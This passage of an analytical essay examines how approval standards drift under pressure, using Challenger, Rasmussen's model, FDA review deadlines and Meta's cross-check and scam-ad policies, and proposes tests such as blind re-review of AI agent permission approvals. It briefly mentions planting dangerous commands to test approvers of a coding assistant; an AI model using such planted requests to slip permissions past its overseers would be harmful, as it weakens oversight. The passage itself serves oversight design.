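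Lund later testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." Until then, Thiokol had always had to prove that it was ready. There had been no flights below 53°F, so nobody could prove either, and the outcome depended on who had to supply the proof. The same shift happens in a software company when engineers no longer have to show that a permission is safe and the security team has to show that it is dangerous.

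The managers also had better evidence than they used. They compared only the flights with damaged O-rings, which had taken place in both warm and cold weather. When the Commission included the undamaged flights, it found damage on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four at 63°F or below. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be less than 1%. An AI company that logs its incidents but not its ordinary uses can't make this comparison.

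### Rasmussen's moving boundary

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Jens Rasmussen, 1997) gives a more general account of how organisations get closer to an accident. In his model, people at work move freely within a space bounded by financial failure, unbearable workload and unsafe work. Managers push people away from financial failure, and people move away from exhausting work of their own accord. People also constantly try small changes to their routines, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of gas molecules, but the two pressures give these changes an overall direction towards the safety boundary.

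Rasmussen thinks well-protected systems are especially prone to drift. When a system has several defences, breaching one has no visible effect, so the defences can weaken without causing an accident. Whether one team's decision is safe also depends on what other teams have done. For example, the security team may let an AI agent read customer records only because a network filter is in place, and the infrastructure team may later loosen the filter without knowing that the security team relied on it. Rasmussen finds this pattern in the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge in Belgium, where people responsible for the ship's design, cargo, passengers and timetable had each tried to save money or time.

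This account suggests checking the direction of changes. If a company were making changes only because it was learning, some of them should make work slower or more expensive. A long series of changes that all save the deployers time is a warning sign, but not proof, because deployers rarely request restrictions even when approvers are doing their job well.

*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces the drift towards the boundary in simulations. The simulations show that the account is consistent, but they can't show how strong the pressures are in a real company, because the modellers built those pressures in.

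Rasmussen doubts that wider safety margins help for long, because people adapt and use them up. Safety campaigns work only while somebody keeps them going. He prefers to make the boundary visible to the people near it. For a coding agent, this could mean a warning whenever a new permission, combined with those already granted, would let customer data leave the company.

### Do AI developers show the same pattern?

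In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) study the Challenger disaster, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019. They draw four mechanisms from these cases and earlier research, and they believe all four are now at work at the leading AI developers.

Production pressure comes from competition between the companies and between the United States and China, and it forces people who urge caution to prove their case. Past success gives false assurance, so each model released without a catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next. Structural secrecy, Vaughan's term, means that the division of labour keeps warnings from decision-makers. As evidence, Barkett and colleagues cite safety researchers who resigned and said their companies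 put products first. The last mechanism is the erosion of independent oversight, because AI developers write, apply and enforce their own frontier safety frameworks. Barkett and colleagues compare this to Boeing employees certifying Boeing's aircraft on the regulator's behalf.

The three disasters can show how drift works but not how often it happens, as Barkett and colleagues acknowledge. They say they chose these cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly. If 90% of organisations under commercial pressure had all four mechanisms, three disasters picked at random would all show them 73% of the time, even if the mechanisms did nothing to cause disasters. To find out whether the mechanisms raise the risk, researchers would also need to study organisations that had them and didn't fail, and these seldom get a public inquiry. Barkett and colleagues also cite a review of 33 studies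 that found the same dynamics in five industries, but it covered studies that applied the idea of normalized deviance, so it can't supply a rate either.

Feynman's work on the main engines provides a small part of the missing comparison. The engines worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight, but when he examined them to see whether the problem went beyond the boosters, he found a similar loosening of the rules. This suggests that standards can drift for a long time without causing a disaster, so a record without disasters doesn't show that the standards have held.

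Hindsight also makes it hard to tell justified widening from drift. Investigators know which warning mattered, whereas NASA's engineers saw unexpected problems in many parts on every mission. Anyone who reads an AI company's records after an accident will likewise find warnings that looked ordinary at the time.

Barkett and colleagues concede that what we know about AI developers also fits companies that are learning under difficult conditions. As a partial test, they suggest checking what prompts a company to revise its framework. A company that is learning would revise it after new safety information, while one that is normalizing deviance would revise it after competitive events, such as a rival's launch. This is a good idea, but a rival's launch may also provide safety information by revealing how dangerous a capability is in practice. Developers also revise their frameworks too rarely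 for a clear pattern to emerge soon. A company's own approval records allow stronger tests because they contain hundreds of decisions.

### Testing a company's approvals

The simplest test is to check what each widening was based on. Someone outside both teams records what had changed since the company set the old limit, such as a new test result, a new safeguard, or only the arrival of another request. If a growing share of widenings are based on requests alone, the company is probably drifting. However, NASA would have passed a version of this test that accepted any new analysis, since its engineers produced analyses to justify flying with damaged O-rings. The person checking should also ask whether the evidence covers the new use, and whether the approver wrote down in advance what result would reverse the decision.

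Planted requests measure whether approvers still read carefully. The company mixes requests it knows are dangerous in with real ones, blocks the planted ones from taking effect, and counts how many the approvers catch. Researchers have already tried planted commands on users of Claude Code. Suppose the rule stays the same, and the security team catches 45 of 50 planted requests in January but 35 of 50 in June. The catch rate has fallen by 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 35 points. The comparison is fair only if the planted requests are equally hard to spot in both months. Approvers who learn to recognise them will also look more careful than they are.

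A company can also track what share of its permissions it later withdraws. It should compare permissions over equal periods, such as the first year after each was granted, and separate those withdrawn as dangerous from those withdrawn because nobody needed them any more. A rising share withdrawn as dangerous suggests that approvals are getting worse, unless the company has just started checking more carefully. A low share means little if nobody checks, so someone should investigate a random sample of the permissions still in force.

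After losing a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, NASA set up an engineering centre to re-examine recurring problems that engineers had judged harmless. Vaughan questioned whether the centre would have enough influence to overturn long-standing judgments. A company can learn more from such a review if it hides the original decisions from the reviewers.

Suppose the software company draws 200 requests at random from those its security team decided two years ago. The team had approved 120 and refused 80. Today's approvers judge the same requests without seeing the earlier decisions, the dates or the requesters' names, and they approve 160.

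| | Approved on re-review | Refused on re-review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved originally | 116 | 4 | 120 |
| Refused originally | 44 | 36 | 80 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

Because the requests are identical, the rise from 60% to 80% can't be due to engineers asking for safer things than they used to. A company that only compared this year's approval rate with an earlier one couldn't rule out that explanation.

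Reviewers are never perfectly consistent, so some answers would change even if the standard had stayed the same, but these changes should go about equally in both directions. Here, 44 answers changed to yes and four to no. If each direction were equally likely, the chance of 44 or more of the 48 changes being to yes would be less than one in a billion. The 95% confidence interval for the rise in the approval rate is about 14 to 26 percentage points.

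The sample has to include requests that the team originally approved. If the company re-reviewed only the 80 refusals, every changed decision would be an approval, so ordinary inconsistency would look like a looser standard.

The result shows that approvers now say yes more often to the same requests, which could have several explanations. The company may have added a network filter that makes many of the requests safer, or it may now know more about how the agent behaves. The approvers may remember which requests turned out well, or they may be careless because their answers in an exercise have no consequences.

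To tell better evidence from a looser standard, the company can have a different group of approvers repeat the review using only the evidence and safeguards that existed at the time of the original decision. If they approve about 120 requests, better evidence and safeguards probably account for the widening. If they approve about 160, today's approvers are more lenient on the same facts. This could be drift, or the original team may have been too strict. Specialists could then examine the 44 requests that changed to yes in much greater depth than an approver normally can. If nearly all of them are harmless, the old standard was probably too strict.

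None of this shows whether deployers' pressure caused the change. To test that, the company could tell reviewers, for a randomly chosen half of the requests, that a team needs the answer today to meet its launch date. If reviewers approve more of those requests, pressure is affecting their decisions. With 100 requests in each half, though, a gap between 70% and 60% approval could easily arise by chance. To detect a gap of that size reliably, the company would need about 350 requests in each half.

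## Did deadlines and user fees lead drug reviewers to approve too readily?

A company must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new drug in the United States. FDA scientists study the trial results, and the FDA approves or refuses the drug. The FDA is the approver, the company is the deployer, and the permitted set is every drug that doctors may prescribe. Researchers can study these decisions far more easily than decisions inside an AI company, because the FDA publishes the date of each approval and a later warning or withdrawal often reveals that something went wrong.

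### What the companies pay for

For two decades before 1992, the FDA had no time limit on its reviews of new drugs, as Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) explain in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*. Critics complained that it was too slow. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies began to pay fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and the FDA agreed to finish nine out of ten reviews on time. The limit was six months for priority drugs, which treat a disease that has no other satisfactory treatment or greatly improve on existing drugs, and 12 months for all others. The 12-month limit fell to ten months in 1997. Average review times dropped from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

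A company owes the fee whether the FDA approves or refuses its drug, and either decision meets the deadline, so the law didn't pay the FDA to approve drugs. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) recounts that critics still saw a conflict of interest, because the FDA would come to depend on drug companies for its funding. Congress also has to renew the programme every five years, and the FDA negotiates the terms with the industry first, which gives dissatisfied companies some leverage.

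The deadlines put more direct pressure on reviewers. If the FDA missed too many, it could lose tens of millions of dollars that paid its staff. Carpenter and colleagues point out that anyone can see a missed deadline at once, whereas the harm from a hasty approval takes years to appear, if it ever does. A deadline also makes it harder for reviewers to ask for more evidence, and in Henry and Ottaviani's approval model, the ability to ask for more keeps the approver's bar above break-even.

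### Approvals in the last two months

Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn tested whether this pressure caused harm in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008). They collected approval times going back to 1950 for new molecular entities, which are drugs whose active ingredient the FDA had never approved before. They compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. Those approved just before a deadline more often had safety problems later.

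FDA officials disputed the study. Carpenter returned to the question in 2012 with different co-authors and data from a longer period, covering 1,034 drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008.

The 2012 study is strong evidence that deadlines changed when the FDA approved drugs. Among priority drugs still under review, the chance of approval was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and by the eighth month it had fallen to about a twelfth of its sixth-month level. Before the deadlines existed, it did not peak in the sixth month. For other drugs, the peak came in the twelfth month when the limit was 12 months, and moved to the tenth month when the limit was cut to 10.

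Carpenter and colleagues studied the safety of 337 drugs that the FDA approved between 1993 and 2007. They adjusted for the disease, the year, priority status, the company's experience and the number of earlier drugs for the same disease. The table compares drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with all others. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, and those for 2012 are calculated from the published standard errors.

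| What happened after approval | 2008 study, odds ratio | 2012 study, odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 (1.3 to 27.8) | 6.9 (1.5 to 32) |
| New black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind | 4.4 (1.2 to 20.5) | 3.3 (1.2 to 8.7) |
| Company stopped selling a dosage form | 3.3 (1.5 to 7.5) | 1.5 (0.8 to 2.9) |

Safety alerts were also about 70% more frequent for the drugs from the last two months.

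The study gives good reason to think that the risk was higher, but its estimates of how much higher are very imprecise because withdrawals are rare. If 2% of other drugs were withdrawn, an odds ratio of 6.9 would imply a rate of about 12% for the drugs from the last two months, but the confidence interval would allow anything from 3% to 39%.

Drugs approved near the deadline could be riskier even if nobody rushed, because reviewers may approve the easy drugs early and spend all the available time on the doubtful ones. Carpenter and colleagues tried to account for this by matching similar drugs. They also compared the drugs with others that had taken about as long to review before 1992, when there was no deadline. The association held in both checks, though they accept that unmeasured differences could still explain some of it.

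A bigger limitation is that the sample contains only drugs the FDA approved, so it can't show whether deadlines led the agency to approve drugs it would otherwise have refused. Without the deadlines, the FDA might have approved the same drugs three months later, with better instructions for doctors.

Carpenter and colleagues suspect that this is what happened. The FDA settles a drug's label, which tells doctors about its dangers, at the end of the review, when time is shortest. They also found that the FDA sent fewer drugs to its outside advisory committees once it had deadlines. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline seemed even less likely to go to a committee, but this result was statistically significant in only one of two models. If Carpenter and colleagues are right, the deadlines mainly weakened the checking and did not change the rule for approval.

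### The December rush

Reviewers also hurry without a legal deadline. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that 18.64% of drug approvals in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea came in December, about two and a half times the average for the other months. Approvals also rose at the ends of months and before each country's main holidays.

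In NRI Digital's *When deadlines turn deadly*, Cohen attributes the pattern to people liking to clear their desks before a new year. Formal targets don't explain it, since the FDA's financial year, for example, ends in September. The researchers accounted for each drug's disease, market size and priority status to check that regulators weren't leaving the most complex drugs until December.

Drugs approved in these rushes had significantly more reports of hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths, and Cohen and colleagues found the strongest association among the drugs that regulators had hurried most. These reports are a rough measure of harm, because a doctor who files one only suspects that the drug was to blame, and many doctors never file any. But doctors have no obvious reason to report more side effects from a drug just because a regulator approved it in December.

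Abolishing user fees would not end the December rush, since reviewers seem to create it themselves. Checking can weaken in this way without any deployer asking for it, and a company that measured only the pressure from its product teams would miss this weakening.

Cohen and colleagues propose that regulators either spread approvals more evenly over the year or put some drugs from busy periods in a "holding tank" and review them again before final approval. A software company could do something similar for the permissions it grants its AI agents in release week. The delay would do much less harm there, because holding up a permission for a week rarely leads to deaths.

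### What patients gained from speed

Ernst Berndt and colleagues studied the whole user-fee programme in *Industry Funding of the FDA* (2005). They found it sped up approvals considerably, beyond what earlier trends would have produced. The share of drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons did not differ significantly before and after 1992.

This is less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose 3% of 250 drugs were withdrawn before the law, and the true rate then doubled to 6% for the next 250. A standard test would miss the increase more than half the time.

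Berndt and Carpenter could also both be right, because they measured different things. The 1992 law set deadlines, which cut the time for each review, and funded more reviewers. Staff at the FDA's drug centre rose from 1,041 in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005. The extra reviewers may have improved most decisions while the deadlines made some worse, leaving the overall withdrawal rate about the same.

In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), Tomas Philipson, Berndt and two colleagues then compared the gains and losses. They estimated that earlier access to drugs under the user-fee laws was worth the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. For the losses, they counted the harm from drugs that companies had submitted under these laws and that were later withdrawn for safety reasons. Their estimate of this harm, which they called an extreme upper bound, was 56,000 years of life, or 40% of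 their lowest estimate of the gain.

The estimated loss is an upper bound only for drugs that were withdrawn. It leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on the market with late or inadequate warnings, which is the kind of harm rushed labels would cause. The gains are estimated from what buyers were willing to pay, so they are too high if some drugs worked less well than patients and doctors believed. Still, the omitted harms would have to be large to reverse the result. Faster review was probably good for patients overall, even if the last weeks before a deadline were a bad time to make decisions.

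Drugs can also reach the market sooner without a faster review. In 2012 Congress created the breakthrough therapy programme, under which the FDA gives companies with promising drugs more advice during trials. Amitabh Chandra and colleagues found that the programme shortened late-stage development by 23%, with no sign that the drugs were less safe. Companies waste less time collecting the wrong evidence when they know early what the approver wants.

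### Was the FDA too strict to begin with?

If the FDA demanded too much evidence before 1992, some loosening was an improvement. Many economists believe it did demand too much, because people blame a regulator much more for approving a dangerous drug than for delaying a good one. After a dangerous drug is approved, the victims can be identified, and Congress holds hearings. Patients who die while a good drug is delayed die of their disease, and their families seldom know that a treatment was waiting for approval.

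The thalidomide case probably strengthened this bias. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, refused to approve the sedative in the early 1960s despite repeated pressure from the company that wanted to sell it. The drug turned out to cause severe birth defects, and President Kennedy gave Kelsey a well-deserved medal. Reviewers could not expect similar recognition for approving a good drug six months early.

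Congress responded to thalidomide in 1962 by requiring companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. The number of new drugs reaching the market each year fell by more than half. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman found little sign that the missing drugs would have been mostly useless, and estimated that consumers lost more from not getting them than they gained from avoiding bad drugs.

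Peltzman's figures depend on an estimate of how many new drugs there would have been without the law. That estimate is uncertain because introductions had already started to fall before 1962. The argument about blame also assumes that the victims of delay stay silent, but in 1988 AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to drugs. Carpenter and colleagues quote an activist who later regretted what the campaign had achieved, because toxic drugs had reached patients without rigorous evidence that they worked.

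In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat asked how strict the FDA should be. By convention, the chance that a useless drug passes a trial is limited to 2.5%. A lower limit lets fewer useless drugs through but rejects more good ones. Isakov and colleagues calculated the limit that would do the least total harm for each disease, weighing the side effects of a useless drug against the suffering a good drug would have prevented.

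For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few treatments, the best limit was around 25%, ten times the usual 2.5%. For prostate cancer, which is usually much less deadly, it was a little over 1%. The usual limit was therefore far too strict for pancreatic cancer and somewhat too loose for prostate cancer. The exact figures depend on how one compares a death from cancer with a side effect, but it is hard to dispute that patients with deadlier diseases and fewer treatments should accept more risk.

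By this reasoning, a regulator that relaxed its standard only for the deadliest diseases would be correcting a mistake. If it relaxed the standard equally for all drugs, or most for those whose makers pushed hardest, it would also approve drugs that should have failed. These cases can't be told apart from an average approval rate. A software company would have the same problem if it required as much proof of safety before letting its agent read public documentation as before letting it delete customer records.

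### Changes in the law and changes in judgement

The law accounts for some of the FDA's apparent leniency. The 1962 law requires "substantial evidence" that a drug works, which the FDA usually took to mean two good trials. The 1992 user-fee law changed how quickly the FDA had to decide, but not that requirement. The same year, however, the FDA formally adopted accelerated approval for serious diseases. This lets it rely on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumour size that is reasonably likely to predict whether patients will live longer or feel better. The company must then run further trials to confirm the benefit. In 1997 Congress also made clear that one good trial could be enough if other evidence supported it.

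These were public decisions to accept less evidence in return for earlier access. A reviewer who approves a cancer drug after a single trial under these rules may be as careful as one who required two trials in 1985.

The FDA did approve drugs on less evidence afterwards. Jonathan Darrow, Avorn and Aaron Kesselheim reported in *FDA Approval and Regulation of Pharmaceuticals, 1983–2018* (2020) that at least two main trials supported 81% of new drugs in 1995–1997 but only 53% in 2015–2017. The law allowed the FDA to accept a single trial but didn't require it to. Companies also developed more treatments for rare diseases, which may have too few patients for two large trials.

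The figures can't show how much of the fall came from the new rules, how much from the new mix of drugs, and how much from reviewers who had grown easier to convince. Separating these causes would take a blind re-review of old applications under the old rules.

### Pressure from above

The inspector general of the US health department surveyed FDA drug reviewers for a 2003 report, and about 18% of those who answered said they had felt pressure to approve a drug, or recommend approval, despite reservations about its safety, effectiveness or quality. According to Carpenter and colleagues, staff also told the inspector general that they had too little time to debate applications, and both staff and inspectors worried that deadlines made the FDA rush drug labels.

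That is a lot of reviewers, but it is unclear from the figure how many drugs the pressure affected or whether the reviewers' doubts were justified. Reviewers may also feel pressured by a supervisor who has good reasons to disagree.

In 2023 Peter Marks, who ran the FDA centre responsible for gene therapies, approved Elevidys for four- and five-year-olds over the objections of staff. Elevidys is Sarepta's gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a disease that destroys boys' muscles and usually kills them as young adults. The approval relied on a surrogate endpoint, the amount of a replacement protein in the boys' muscles.

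A larger trial then missed its main goal, as treated boys had not improved significantly more than untreated boys on a scale of movement after a year. In June 2024 Marks nonetheless overruled the review teams and two senior officials and extended approval to patients aged four and over, including those who could no longer walk.

Marks had a serious argument. Treated boys did better on some of the trial's secondary measures, such as how fast they could stand up from the floor. Boys with Duchenne don't regain the muscle they lose, so waiting years for a clearer answer would have denied many of them the chance to benefit. Isakov and colleagues' reasoning supports accepting weaker evidence for a disease like this. But that evidence still has to suggest that the treatment works, and a good result on a secondary measure is more likely to be luck because a trial has several of them.

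In 2025, two teenagers who could not walk died of liver failure after receiving Elevidys. That November, the FDA withdrew its approval for patients who can't walk and added a black-box warning. The deaths show why it mattered that the approval covered patients for whom the evidence was weakest, though they don't prove that Marks judged the 2024 evidence wrongly.

Neither fees nor a deadline explains this decision. Families had campaigned for the therapy, and Marks openly favoured flexibility for rare diseases. He had the formal authority to approve it and did so against the advice of the best-informed people at the FDA. The usual worry about real authority is instead that a busy approver signs whatever better-informed people propose. Outsiders can judge the decision only because the FDA published the dissenting reviews alongside Marks's explanation.

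### The national priority vouchers

In June 2025 the FDA announced a much faster review route, the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher programme. It aimed to decide in one or two months on drugs that served one of five national priorities, such as affordable medicine or manufacturing in the United States. According to FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*, these drugs must meet the same legal requirements as any others. So if the programme made approval easier, the FDA must have applied those requirements differently.

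Some reviews took less than two months. The FDA reached a decision on the lung cancer drug zongertinib 44 days after filing (FDA, 2026). It approved orforglipron, Eli Lilly's obesity pill, 50 days after filing and 294 days before its user-fee deadline, according to Lachman Consultants' *First NME Approved Through Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Program* (2026).

Counting from the filing date leaves out part of the work. FDA staff normally have 60 days before filing to check that an application is complete. Lilly wanted them to do it in one week, and the two sides settled on two, according to *FDA's new expedited drug program raises legal questions and concerns* (Perrone, 2026). But companies with vouchers could submit data in stages, so reviewers could start early. Marty Makary, the commissioner who created the programme, said the FDA had saved time by cutting idle periods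 and talking to companies constantly.

But seven current or recently departed employees, speaking anonymously, described confusion and alarm to Perrone. One said that data about the chemistry of Lilly's pill seemed to be missing, and that a senior official told reviewers they could overlook the regulations if the science was sound. George Tidmarsh, then the head of the drug centre, declined to sign approvals under the programme because he doubted it was legal. Sara Brenner, the FDA's principal deputy commissioner, was next in line and also declined. The job then went to a deputy of Vinay Prasad, the official who led the committee that chose drugs for vouchers.

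Accounts of who made the decisions conflict. The FDA said that review teams made independent recommendations, a council of senior officials discussed them, and the relevant centre made the decision as usual. Makary chaired the council but could not vote on whether a drug deserved approval, according to BioSpace's *FDA's New Voucher Program Hints at Broader Policy Agenda, Making Many Uncomfortable*. Perrone's sources said that the council voted on approvals and the reviewers who had read the data had no vote.

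The programme gave the FDA's leaders a stake in quick decisions. Makary had promised fast approvals, and the White House repeatedly announced vouchers alongside deals with drug companies to cut prices. The advocacy group CSPI (2026) pointed out that ten of the 22 drugs with vouchers belong to companies with such deals. This doesn't prove favouritism, since the largest companies are likely to have both promising drugs and prices that a president wants to cut. But a reviewer with doubts about one of these drugs had to raise them with leaders who had publicly promised a quick answer.

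The FDA also expanded the programme, which it had presented as a pilot for no more than five drugs, and had awarded 18 vouchers by January 2026. Meanwhile, a fifth of the drug centre's staff had left within a year. Janet Woodcock, a former senior FDA official, warned in Bloomberg Law's *Former FDA Drug Chief Warns About Focus on Speed in Voucher Plan* that reviewers would have to scramble and that all other applications would probably suffer. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the agency still had more than 1,000 vacancies in November.

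Peter Stein, who ran the FDA's Office of New Drugs until the administration dismissed him in 2025, called the timetable almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers". He argued that because companies take seven to 12 years to develop a drug, a review of several months is reasonable but a two-month review isn't. Eglovitch (2026) reported his remarks in *DIA*, as well as the defence that fast-track programmes get treatments to patients sooner. The former FDA lawyer Dan Troy told Perrone that federal law gives the commissioner broad freedom to reorganise reviews.

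Reviewers could still delay or reject drugs chosen for fast review. In January 2026 the FDA delayed decisions on two voucher drugs, partly over safety concerns that included a patient's death. It later rejected bitopertin, Disc Medicine's treatment for a rare blood disease, after four months. The trial had met its goal, but that goal was a surrogate endpoint, and the FDA objected to relying on it, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA rejects Disc's rare disease drug despite commissioner's voucher*. BioSpace's *Disc's FDA Rejection Raises Questions About Commissioner's Vouchers* reports that the agency had known about the problem when it awarded the voucher. Whoever chose the drug for fast review had evidently not settled whether its evidence was good enough.

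Makary left in May 2026, and by June the FDA had disbanded the review council. In November, Reuters reported that the agency had shelved the programme, but the health department denied this. McGovern (2026) reported in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* that the FDA had approved 12 of the 22 drugs, some at least eight months early, and had awarded no vouchers since Makary left. Career scientists were again setting the timetable for the nine drugs still under review. One of the latest approvals, a pancreatic cancer drug, had taken about as long as a breakthrough cancer drug usually does.

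It is too early to know whether the fast reviews missed anything, because the first approval came only in December 2025 and safety problems often take years to emerge. Perrone's sources also said that staff chose some of the early drugs because they would be quick to check, so those drugs may be safer than average. The sample is also small. Even if none of the 12 drugs is ever withdrawn, that record would be compatible with a withdrawal rate as high as 22%, several times the usual rate for new drugs.

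## What happened to platform rules when enforcing them cost revenue?

At a social media company, the people who write and enforce the rules work for the business that earns money from what the rules allow, whereas the FDA doesn't sell the drugs it approves. Policy teams decide which posts and advertisements may appear, and integrity teams, which fight fraud and abuse, find and remove what isn't allowed. Together, these teams are the approver. The product, partnership and advertising teams are the deployer, because they are responsible for growth and sales. The permitted set is everything that may stay on the platform.

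A banned advertiser stops paying the platform, and a celebrity whose post disappears may complain to an executive, while the harm from leaving a bad post up falls mostly on users. But platforms also remove a lot of content by mistake. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, was making about 100 million attempts a day to enforce its rules when its Oversight Board examined them. Even 99% accuracy would mean a million mistakes a day, so some leniency corrects real errors.

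### Extra review for important accounts

Meta started the programme now called cross-check in 2013 to prevent mistaken removals. Meta normally takes a post down when software or a reviewer decides it breaks the rules. If the account was on a cross-check list, Meta left the post up and sent it for another review. The lists included elected officials, journalists, human rights groups and business partners. According to Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system*, the company listed high-value advertisers partly "to protect revenue".

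Until September 2020, most Meta employees could add an account to the lists. By October 2021, the lists covered about 660,000 users and other entities, such as pages and groups. If they were empty in 2013, they grew by an average of about 80,000 entries a year. An employee who looked after an advertiser had a reason to add it, but hardly anyone had a reason to remove it. Exceptions accumulate in the same way in computer security.

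In September 2021, the public learned how large the programme was when the Wall Street Journal published documents from Frances Haugen, a former Meta employee. Meta then asked for advice from the Oversight Board, which reviews its decisions about content. Meta has to respond publicly to the board's policy advice but doesn't have to follow it.

According to the Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program*, published in December 2022, Meta reviewed a listed account's post up to five times before removing it. Any reviewer could end the process by clearing the post, but Meta could not remove it until a specialist team had reviewed it at the third stage. Suppose each reviewer wrongly clears one bad post in ten, independently of the others. An ordinary user's bad post comes down once the first reviewer catches it, but a listed account's post then goes through at least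 two more reviews, and the probability that someone wrongly clears it is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. With all four extra reviews, it is 34%.

The extra reviews also cleared many posts that Meta had wrongly flagged. Reviewers overturned 30% to 90% of the original decisions about listed accounts, depending on the period. Meta treated a high overturn rate as a sign that cross-check was working, but the rate also rises when reviewers clear posts that broke the rules. The Board saw no evidence that Meta checked whether the final decisions were right.

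Posts stayed up while they awaited a decision, which took more than five days on average and about 12 days for posts from the United States. One post waited 222 days. Since most people see a post when it is new, a late removal prevents little harm. The Board cites press reports that the footballer Neymar posted intimate images of another person without consent, and that people viewed them 56 million times before Meta took them down. Meta blamed the delay on a backlog. It also told the Board that it had only removed the content, although the normal penalty was to disable the account.

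The Board concluded that Meta had designed cross-check more to satisfy business concerns than to protect vulnerable voices. Meta set an account's priority partly by the seniority of the executive who would have to deal with a mistake. The United States and Canada had 9% of Facebook's monthly users but produced 42% of the posts reviewed through cross-check lists. Some of this gap may reflect where famous people live, but the two countries were also Meta's most lucrative markets, with about 12 times as much revenue per person as Asia-Pacific. Meta had a team to enrol government officials but no comparable system for finding journalists at risk.

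Some accounts also had automatic exemptions from particular rules, which blocked almost any enforcement of those rules, even when a human reviewer had found a violation. Meta admitted that some accounts had received different exemptions from different teams, which together shielded them from many kinds of enforcement. This could happen without any team deciding to exempt an account so broadly.

### What Meta changed

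From September 2020, only a designated group could add accounts to the lists. In 2022 Meta set criteria for adding and removing accounts and made most entries expire after a year, so someone now has to make a case for keeping those accounts on the lists. Government accounts have no default expiry date. Meta also extended a version of the extra review to posts by ordinary users, though these posts might not get it when reviewers were busy.

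Meta accepted 11 of the Board's 32 recommendations in full and 15 in part, refused five, and was still considering one, according to a March 2023 update to *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (Clegg, 2021).

| What the Board recommended | Meta's reply |
|---|---|
| Don't delay all action on potentially severe violations | Accepted; it already removed some extremely severe content before the extra review |
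| Have two separate teams approve automatic exemptions | Accepted |
| Keep business considerations out of reviews that matter for human rights | Accepted in part; such considerations "will always be inherent" to its activities |
| Require more than one employee to approve each addition to a list | Accepted in part; it preferred audits, because extra approvers would take staff from urgent work |
| Remove accounts that often break the rules | Accepted in part; violations could bring an audit forward but were not enough by themselves |
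| Publicly mark protected officials and business partners | Refused; marking could make them targets |

Meta's legal and partnerships teams continued to judge who qualified for three of the six lists. Partnerships staff know these accounts well, but they also have to keep the account holders happy. Meta pointed out that its operations team, which handles the other three lists, doesn't report to the public policy team, but added that all teams "ladder up to the same leadership".

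In a later report, Meta said it could not share how many entities it had added to the lists, so outsiders can't tell whether the new controls have stopped the growth.

### A limit on what enforcement may cost

Both revenue and legitimate worries about censorship influenced the cross-check program. Fraudulent advertisements show the effect of revenue pressure more clearly, because hardly anyone defends them as free expression.

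Late in 2024, Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods, according to internal documents that Reuters reported on in November 2025 (The Pulitzer Prizes, *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*). Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said the true figure was lower, but wouldn't provide it. He also said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months.

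According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only if its software was at least 95% certain of fraud. At 95% certainty, there are 19 fraudsters for every honest business, so the threshold makes sense if banning an honest advertiser is 19 times as bad as letting a fraudster continue. That weighting is generous to advertisers when the fraudsters are taking people's savings, even though a mistaken ban can badly hurt an honest small business.

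Meta charged higher advertising prices to suspected fraudsters who fell below the threshold. Stone said this made them less competitive in Meta's auctions, and that in tests, scam reports fell and revenue dropped slightly. But fraudsters who could afford the higher prices stayed on the platform, and Meta earned more from each advertisement it sold them.

Meta also gave large advertisers more chances. It blocked a small advertiser only after catching it promoting financial fraud at least eight times, while some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes without being shut down.

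According to the documents, in the first half of 2025 the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was not allowed to take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. "We have specific revenue guardrails," wrote the manager in charge. Stone replied that the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

A limit like this can override the written rules. Suppose the team ranks suspicious advertisers by the probability of fraud and bans them from the top down. Each ban uses up some of the revenue the team is allowed to lose. When that allowance runs out, the team has to stop, even if the next advertiser is 97% likely to be a fraudster. Company policy still forbids fraud and the official threshold for a ban is still 95%, but the effective threshold is the probability the team had reached when the allowance ran out.

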